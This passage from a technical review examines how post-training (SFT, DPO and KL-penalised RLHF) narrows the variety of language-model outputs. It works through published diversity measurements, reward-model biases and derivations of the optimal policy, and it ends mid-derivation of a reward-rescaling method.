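Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's parameters. Jang and colleagues built models with parameters $\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$ and gave them all the same prompt with three examples. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model. Setting $\alpha = 1.25$ moves the parameters a quarter further from the base model than the developer's training did.

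| Share of the update applied (α) | OLMo-2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The distance from the target grew with the size of the update, apart from a negligible dip for OLMo-2 at the start. The probability of the model's most likely answer also grew, reaching 95 percent for Qwen2.5 at $\alpha = 1.25$. The largest update is therefore unlikely to have simply scrambled the model, since scrambling should lower that probability.

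The prompt format had little effect on OLMo-2 after SFT, which scored 0.317 with the examples and 0.321 in the normal chat format. Qwen2.5 scored 0.459 with the examples and 0.540 in the chat format, so the format explains a little under a quarter of the gap between its base and tuned models. The rest comes from the parameters. Since $\tau$ combines everything the developer did, scaling it cannot identify which examples or which training method caused the change.

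### The same stages with different data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three lines of models that all began with the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. The Think line learned to write out reasoning through SFT on about 2.3 million responses from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line learned to answer directly through SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

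The test covered 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 responses and removed any written reasoning. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between pairs of answers. This average measures variety without comparing the answers to a target distribution. Each change below is a percentage of the base model's variety.

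| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal in DPO. Both recipes had the same three steps, so the same method can have different effects on variety. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, and on a typical task this second round restored about 40 percent of the variety that the first had removed.

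Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data, since responses from two related teachers are likely to resemble each other. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the number of teachers. The two datasets also differed in subject matter and in whether they included reasoning, and the two rounds of SFT had different starting points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition determines the collapse, but their experiment supports only their weaker statement that the location of the loss "co-varies with data composition". QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the two teachers, had also both been through reinforcement learning, so SFT on their responses could pass on narrowness from that earlier training. The same uncertainty applies to text-davinci-002.

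Written reasoning did not cause the loss of variety in the Think line. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without it, variety hardly changed on most tasks and rose slightly for stories. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 32 percent on a set of geometry problems.

The RL-Zero models lost little variety, but they had also learned less. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93 percent for the finished Think model. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88 percent. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 5 percent of the variety on average but 37 percent on GSM8K. None of this training used a KL penalty, so it is weak evidence about standard RLHF, which includes one in its objective.

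Other studies have found that RLHF does narrow output. Casper and colleagues list several that found less varied samples after reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF made responses more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Karouzos and colleagues also cite studies that found the largest loss of variety at other stages: DPO for storytelling, the reward stage for creative tasks, and SFT for reasoning.

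Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Jang and colleagues measured how far outputs were from the stated odds, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers differed from each other. Like entropy, the second measure does not depend on a target, so a training stage could reduce variety without making calibration worse, or the reverse. The studies also used different tasks, models and training data.

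Finding the cause would require training copies of one base model with different methods on the same data, and with the same method on different data, then testing them all on the same targets. These studies mostly used models that developers had already released. They show that post-training narrows random choices in small open-weight models and that the narrowing can appear before any reinforcement learning, but they do not establish a ranking of SFT, DPO and RLHF that would hold for other models. One popular explanation is that human raters prefer typical text, but this applies to preference data and so cannot directly explain narrowing during SFT on demonstrations.

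### When narrowing is useful

Some of the variety lost in training consists of mistakes. If a base model solves a problem in 8 of 16 attempts and makes a different error in each of the other 8, training that removes the errors makes the answers more alike without losing any correct ones. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all responses and among only the correct ones. Removing errors cannot explain a loss of variety among the correct responses.

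The share of the loss that remained was 83 percent for following precise formatting instructions, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, and 38 percent and less than 10 percent for two sets of programming problems. These shares are approximate because a prompt counts only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. Base models fail more often, so their scores may be based on easier prompts. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, which found that preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality outputs than other models do.

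Variety among correct answers is useful when a user samples many answers and takes the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that were each right about 49 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the model with twice as much variety among its correct answers, and by 7 points for the other.

Removing errors cannot explain the loss of variety in random choices, because both sides of a coin are valid answers and Ansari's distributions contain only numbers within the requested range.

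*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) makes a different argument for concentration, suggesting that mode collapse "might even be a desirable property" when a language model is used to predict what people would write. Let $H$ be the distribution of human text and $M$ the model's. Base training reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,M)$, which is large when the model gives little probability to something people do write. This puts much less pressure on the model to avoid text that no person would write, so a base model produces some of it. The paper compares RLHF to reducing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,H)$, which is large when the model writes things people would not. The comparison holds if human approval stands in for the probability that a person would write the text. A model trained this way may leave out much of what people write, but it should also produce less that no person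 would write.

They also find mode collapse concerning because, in theory, RLHF with a KL penalty should not get stuck on one of several equally good answers. The collapse suggests that real training departs from the theory and may do so in other, more serious ways.

The case for concentration depends on there being bad outputs to avoid, and neither result of a coin flip is bad. When $H$ is a fair coin, even $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,H)$ is lower for a model that answers heads half the time (0) than for one that always answers heads (0.69).

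## How preference data favours typical and majority answers

RLHF and DPO train models on annotators' comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. Annotators can choose easily when one response contains an error, but they choose between two jokes or two first names by taste. Training can turn a slight preference for one answer into a large difference in how often the model gives each.

### From comparisons to a reward

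RLHF first converts the comparisons into a score for each response, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives every response $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Developers train the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a drink suggestion, with coffee and tea as the two replies. If 70 percent of annotators prefer coffee, its reward should be $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ higher than tea's.

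That difference records the 70/30 split, but maximising the reward does not reproduce it. If the model answers "coffee" with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$q\,r(\text{coffee}) + (1-q)\,r(\text{tea})$$

which keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a 51/49 split has the same result. Equal rewards don't help either, because every value of $q$ then earns the same average. Because the reward model scores each reply separately, no pair of rewards makes "tea 30 percent of the time" the single best policy.

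With more than two responses, the highest reward may not go to the one that most annotators rank first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when comparisons are unlimited and each response's reward can be set freely, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 55 percent of annotators rank a daring joke first, a safe joke second and a dull joke third, while the other 45 percent rank them safe, dull, daring. The daring joke beats each of the others 55 percent of the time, so it scores 0.55. The safe joke beats the daring one 45 percent of the time and the dull one every time, so it scores 0.725 and gets the highest reward. A classic criticism of Borda's rule is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that divide people.

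Many developers replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority choice before fitting the rewards. The daring joke would then win, and the 70/30 split in the drinks example would become 100/0. No later training step could recover the lost 30 percent from those labels.

### Typicality bias

Annotators may also share a taste for familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call *typicality bias*. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily read text as truer and better. Their measure of familiarity is the log-probability that a base model gives the text, and they write the reward as

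$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that is the same for every response to the prompt. When a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ holds the trained model near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting the biased reward gives

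$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Training then raises the reference probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales them to add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 5:

| Reference probability | Fifth power | After rescaling |
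|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.01024 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.00243 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.00032 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

This formula leaves a uniform reference distribution unchanged and never changes how the answers rank by probability. It therefore fits poorly with Ansari's finding that only three of 15 tuned models kept their base model's most frequent number. The formula could still describe the preference stage alone, because the reference model in RLHF is normally the model after SFT, and SFT may already have changed the most frequent number.

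*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. On 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, a logistic regression predicted which response was rated more helpful from the difference in their average log-probability per token under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference went from one standard deviation below its average to one above. With all 28,283 pairs and a control for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

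A second test used 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Five smaller base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the test did not control for quality and one dataset's preferences came from GPT-4.

### Problems with the estimate

The estimate of $\alpha$ uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula for the best policy uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. For a one-token answer the two are the same, and $\alpha = 0.57$ with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a power of 6.7. For a 200-token response, the coefficient on the sum is $0.57/200$, and the power falls to 1.03. HelpSteer is therefore evidence of a bias, but it does not show that training raises probabilities to anything near the fifth power.

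Two correct answers can also differ in quality, and the clearer one may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful. Probability and quality are similarly hard to separate in studies of AI judges, which tend to favour responses from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that controlling for each response's probability under the judge model reduced this favouritism by 61 percent, but cautions that this probability may also reflect quality that the judge values.

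A preference for common text could also enter through the reward model, which developers usually build from a pretrained language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten reward models' scores for single words with the words' frequency in English. On a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten gave more common words higher scores. When the analysis controlled for how positive the words were, the effect remained in two of the ten models on the "best" prompt but in eight on a "worst" prompt. The paper suggests that the base model's probabilities carry over into the rewards. More preference data may not remove this influence entirely, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that some value biases survived training on more than 630,000 preferences. The base model's influence can't explain the HelpSteer result, which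 used human ratings directly, but it could have a similar effect in training even if annotators had no typicality bias.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also make writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, collected short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models at each training stage. They measured the stories' surprise per token, meaning how unlikely the tokens were under another family's base model. After SFT, surprise was 9.2 percent lower than in the base model's stories for OLMo-2 and 24.9 percent lower for Zephyr. After DPO, the stage that uses preference data, it was 7.0 and 24.0 percent lower than in the base models' stories, so DPO did not make the stories more predictable by this measure. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that DPO slightly increased variety on three mathematics and coding tasks in their Think line.

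Nik Khah and Bahreini also asked the models to judge which of two stories was better. Training raised the estimated probability of picking the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, although the data could not rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. This tests whether training made the models favour predictable text, so it provides little evidence about whether human annotators favour it.

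### Preference collapse

Even if annotators had no typicality bias and the reward model captured their preferences perfectly, standard RLHF could still exaggerate a majority. With two answers and a uniform reference, the best policy gives them odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{coffee})}{\pi^*(\text{tea})} = e^{(r(\text{coffee})-r(\text{tea}))/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, and tea's share falls from 30 percent to 0.02 percent. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula gives these shares for the majority answer:

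| Annotators who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

A weak preference could therefore heavily skew a random choice. If 55 percent of annotators preferred the reply "7" to "4", a model choosing between the two would answer "7" 88 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

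An uneven reference model can also distort the split, even at $\beta = 1$. If the reference model suggests coffee 1 percent of the time and tea 99 percent, the best policy suggests coffee only 2.3 percent of the time, although 70 percent of annotators prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one side's preferences almost disappear, *preference collapse*. When they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that response length is the cause, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with other common divergences does not remove the reference model's influence.

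Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that typicality bias and the effects of the training objective persist no matter how large the preference dataset is.

### A regulariser that preserves the split

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term $R(\pi)$ that, when added to the reward, makes the best policy match the annotators' preferences. With rewards $r_i$ and probabilities $\pi_i$ for the possible responses, training would maximise

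$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(r_i + R(\pi_i)\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative must be the same for every response:

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

The desired policy is $\pi_i = e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$, which means that $r_i = \log \pi_i + \text{constant}$. The terms $R + \pi R'$ are the derivative of $\pi R$, so

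$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\bigl[\pi R(\pi)\bigr] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

Neither constant affects which policy is best, so both can be dropped, leaving $-\log \pi$. Its average over the model's responses is the entropy, so *preference-matching RLHF* maximises reward plus entropy, with no reference model. In the drinks example, the best policy is exactly 70 percent coffee and 30 percent tea. The entropy term must have a weight of 1, since a weight of 0.1 would again raise the 70:30 ratio to the tenth power.

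This objective failed on real text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless token sequences vastly outnumber meaningful ones and that the reward model scores the meaningless ones unreliably. Their conditional version applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keeps an ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

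They tested the conditional version on pairs of responses by measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's. At $\beta = 1$, the average divergence was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 after standard RLHF, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. These errors are still large, since a model that always chose one of two equally rewarded responses would have a divergence of 0.69. Llama's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards entropy.

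The test compared the model with a reward model rather than with people, and it did not count repeated answers to one prompt. Matching whole responses can also give the wrong frequencies for outcomes. If coffee had one possible wording and tea had ten, and each wording kept its drink's earlier reward, tea would make up 81 percent of the answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in fitting the rewards, where adding near-duplicates of one response can change the scores of others. A reweighted loss can prevent this, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity between responses.

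Slocum and colleagues took a less strict approach. They split the KL penalty into an entropy term with weight $\lambda$ and a separate term with weight $\beta$ that favours responses the reference model finds likely. For two answers, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,p(y)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$. Setting $\lambda = \beta$ gives standard RLHF, and $\lambda = 1$ gives proportional shares apart from the reference model's influence. In tests on Mistral-7B, a larger $\lambda$ increased variety with less damage to the text than raising the temperature, but quality eventually fell. The best results came from values between $\beta$ and 1, and one possible reason is that some of the annotators' disagreement was error.

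### Whether to match annotators' disagreement

Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons, and they cite work attributing much of this disagreement to random noise. If everyone would prefer the same response after careful reading but 30 percent choose the other by mistake, a model that matches the data gives the worse response 30 percent of the time. Exaggerating the majority preference would correct this error. Xiao and colleagues therefore want models to match rater preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

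Even on those prompts, a recorded choice may not reflect a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators rate greetings and routine facts without having an opinion on them, and that they tend to judge by superficial features when rushed. Forcing a choice also hides uncertainty, so the paper recommends an "unsure" option.

A 50/50 split is also ambiguous because it can come from a population in which nobody cares or from two groups with strong opposing views. Always giving the same answer is harmless in the first case but ignores half the population in the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish the two cases, but two can under certain assumptions.

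Annotators' preferences are the wrong target for a random draw with stated odds. If a prompt asks for one flip of a coin weighted 70/30 towards heads, an annotator has no good reason to prefer either "heads" or "tails" as the reply. Preference matching produces heads half the time if annotators' choices split evenly, and every time if they all pick the likelier side. It would produce the correct 70/30 split only if 30 percent of annotators happened to prefer tails.

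## What the KL-penalised reward objective asks for

The reward stage of RLHF maximises average reward minus a KL penalty. A few lines of algebra give the best policy under that objective, without training any model. This helps separate two explanations of mode collapse. The best policy may itself concentrate on a few answers, or it may spread over many answers and training may fail to reach it.

### Reward without a penalty

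Without the penalty, training maximises the average reward alone:

$$J_0(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

As in the drinks example, if a single response has the highest reward, the best policy returns it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response. They therefore attribute the collapse to the objective rather than to errors in the reward or poor exploration.

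Without a KL penalty, the objective does not determine how a model should divide probability among responses that tie for the highest reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one, which produce a tie whenever a prompt has more than one valid response. The resulting distribution then depends on the starting model and the updates. Some recent recipes for training reasoning models do omit the KL penalty.

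### Deriving the best policy

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

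$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Maximising a KL-penalised reward therefore means matching the policy to a target distribution, although developers rarely write that distribution down.

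### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. The reference model supplies the prior, and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence from the reward.

In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a response is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, the evidence $e^{r(y)}$ equals that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution given that the response is inoffensive. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two replies, one with a 90 percent chance of being inoffensive and the other with 45 percent. The best policy then gives the first reply twice as often as the second.

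At $\beta = 0.1$, the same evidence counts ten times, so the odds become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. A Bayesian would need ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength to accept those odds. Korbak and colleagues note that $\beta$ can be absorbed into the scale of the reward. But a reward model fitted to human comparisons already has a scale, so a small $\beta$ exaggerates the annotators' preferences, as it did for coffee and tea.

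The Bayesian reading explains why a penalty helps preserve the reference model's fluency and variety. But as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, it offers little guidance on settings such as the size of the penalty.

### Two valid answers

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

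If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the reference odds remain. If the reference model answers "heads" 60 percent of the time and "tails" 40 percent, the best policy does the same, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is true whether the user asked for a fair coin or a 70/30 coin, because a reward that only checks for a valid answer does not depend on the requested odds.

The same holds when some answers are invalid. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, the reference model with its invalid answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In his example, three valid answers have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two invalid answers share the remaining 0.50. The filtered model gives the valid answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

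The odds between two answers change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. The table shows the effect of a reward gap of 0.1 when the better-rewarded answer starts with a probability of 60 or 40 percent.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share, from 60% | Final share, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 62% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
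| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The last row comes from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a slight bias in the reward towards one wording or one number determines the outcome.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the objective rather than a failure of training. They identify two causes. When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. When rewards are equal, a valid answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare, even if $\beta$ is lowered.

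The word "collapse" fits the first cause better than the second. When valid answers earn equal rewards, the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among them, so the objective preserves any existing bias but does not create one. That bias can still be large, because supervised fine-tuning may already have narrowed the reference model's answers.

A reward gap can also cancel a reference preference. Two answers end up equally likely when

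$$r(b) - r(a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

If "tails" has a reference probability of 40 percent and earns 0.1 more reward than "heads", the best policy is a fair coin at $\beta = 0.247$. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a simulation with 100 possible answers. One good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula gives a balance point of 0.132, and the simulated policy switched its preference between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. The balance point depends on each prompt's rewards and reference probabilities, so one value of $\beta$ will not balance many prompts at once.

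Raising $\beta$ also has a drawback, because it can make invalid replies more common. Suppose a reference model answers "heads" 30 percent of the time, "tails" 20 percent, and gives an invalid reply the other 50 percent. The rewards are 1 for heads, 0.9 for tails and 0 for an invalid reply. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy is almost always valid but splits its answers 80/20 in favour of heads. At $\beta = 0.5$, the split improves to 56 percent heads and 31 percent tails, but 13 percent of replies are invalid.

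### Whether a positive probability prevents collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse. They trained one model to write flawed reasoning steps and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both. They prove that if the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, the best KL-penalised policy does too, since $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive, and they conclude that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic policy.

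The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. In the last row of the table, an answer that starts at 40 percent and has a reward 0.1 lower than its rival's ends with a probability of about $2.5 \times 10^{-44}$. A billion draws a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced it. Juneja and colleagues also note that the policy concentrates on the highest-value actions as the penalty weight approaches zero.

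By contrast, Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that for any share below 100 percent, a large enough reward gap relative to $\beta$ makes the best policy put at least that share of the probability on one strategy, even when the reference gives every strategy some probability. Their proof also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference, the KL formula puts 99 percent of the probability on the better one once the gap reaches $4.6\beta$, which is only 0.23 at $\beta = 0.05$.

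A KL penalty keeps more variety in the model's outputs than no penalty if its coefficient $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the penalty as opposing the pressure to collapse and needing careful tuning.

### Forward and reverse KL

Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. If $p$ is a target and $\pi$ is the model in training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$ is the *forward* KL and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ is the *reverse* KL. In the usual account, which Lambert also gives, forward KL is "mode-covering" and reverse KL is "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak in the distribution).

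A standard example of the difference between forward and reverse KL is fitting a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve over both peaks, because forward KL heavily penalises missing part of the target. Reverse KL instead penalises putting probability where the target has little, so minimising it gives a narrow curve on one peak. Standard RLHF minimises a reverse KL to $\pi^*$, which seems to explain why models return so few different answers.

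GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the labels mislead here. One is that the bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot match both peaks of the target. When they repeated the exercise with a separate adjustable probability for each value, minimising either divergence reproduced both peaks. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a sufficiently flexible model has the same best solution under each.

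The other reason is that the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not from $\pi^*$. Reversing the penalty replaces $\pi^*$ with a different target. With a forward penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, moving a little probability between answers gains nothing at the optimum when

$$r(y) + \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \Lambda$$

for every answer, where $\Lambda$ is a constant. Rearranging gives

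$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

with $\Lambda$ above the highest reward and chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference odds. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, training with a forward penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising the forward KL to $\pi^*$ itself would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from $\pi^*$, which are hard to obtain.

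The direction of the penalty still affects how quickly an answer disappears. Take the 60/40 reference again, with a reward 0.1 higher for the 60 percent answer. The formulas give these shares for the other answer:

| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 7% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴² % | 0.4% |

Under a weak forward penalty, the share falls roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially. A forward penalty can therefore preserve more variety, but an answer that started at 40 percent still falls to 0.4 percent, which barely counts as coverage.

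This difference may explain some experimental results that seem to support the usual labels. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a reverse penalty left a model with one style of solution, while a forward penalty produced several. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse penalty worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful. Neither experiment compared answers with a target distribution.

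The argument about flexibility also depends on whether the network can represent $\pi^*$. Dymetman argues that in practice it often cannot, and that a low $\beta$ then favours concentrated policies. He compares two imperfect policies for the example with three valid answers. One nearly reproduces the filtered model, with a TV distance of 0.07, but gives valid answers only 93 percent of the time. The other puts 88 percent of its probability on a single answer, with a TV distance of 0.54, but gives valid answers 98 percent of the time. Below $\beta \approx 0.064$, the concentrated policy scores higher because its extra 5 percentage points of validity outweigh its larger KL penalty.

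*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) likewise attributes lost diversity to the reverse KL that reward training implicitly minimises. It adds that minimising forward KL to the target instead covers more answers but can also give probability to poor ones. The reverse-KL explanation is more plausible for long chains of reasoning than for coin flips. A network can easily give two tokens equal probability after one prompt, so if it always answers "heads", the reason is probably not that it can't represent the target.

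### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the best policy spreads its probability over all good responses. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), sets a threshold for a good reward. In each batch, it selects as the anchor $z$ the good response with the highest reference probability. It then replaces the reward of every good response $y$ with

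$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. Putting the new reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

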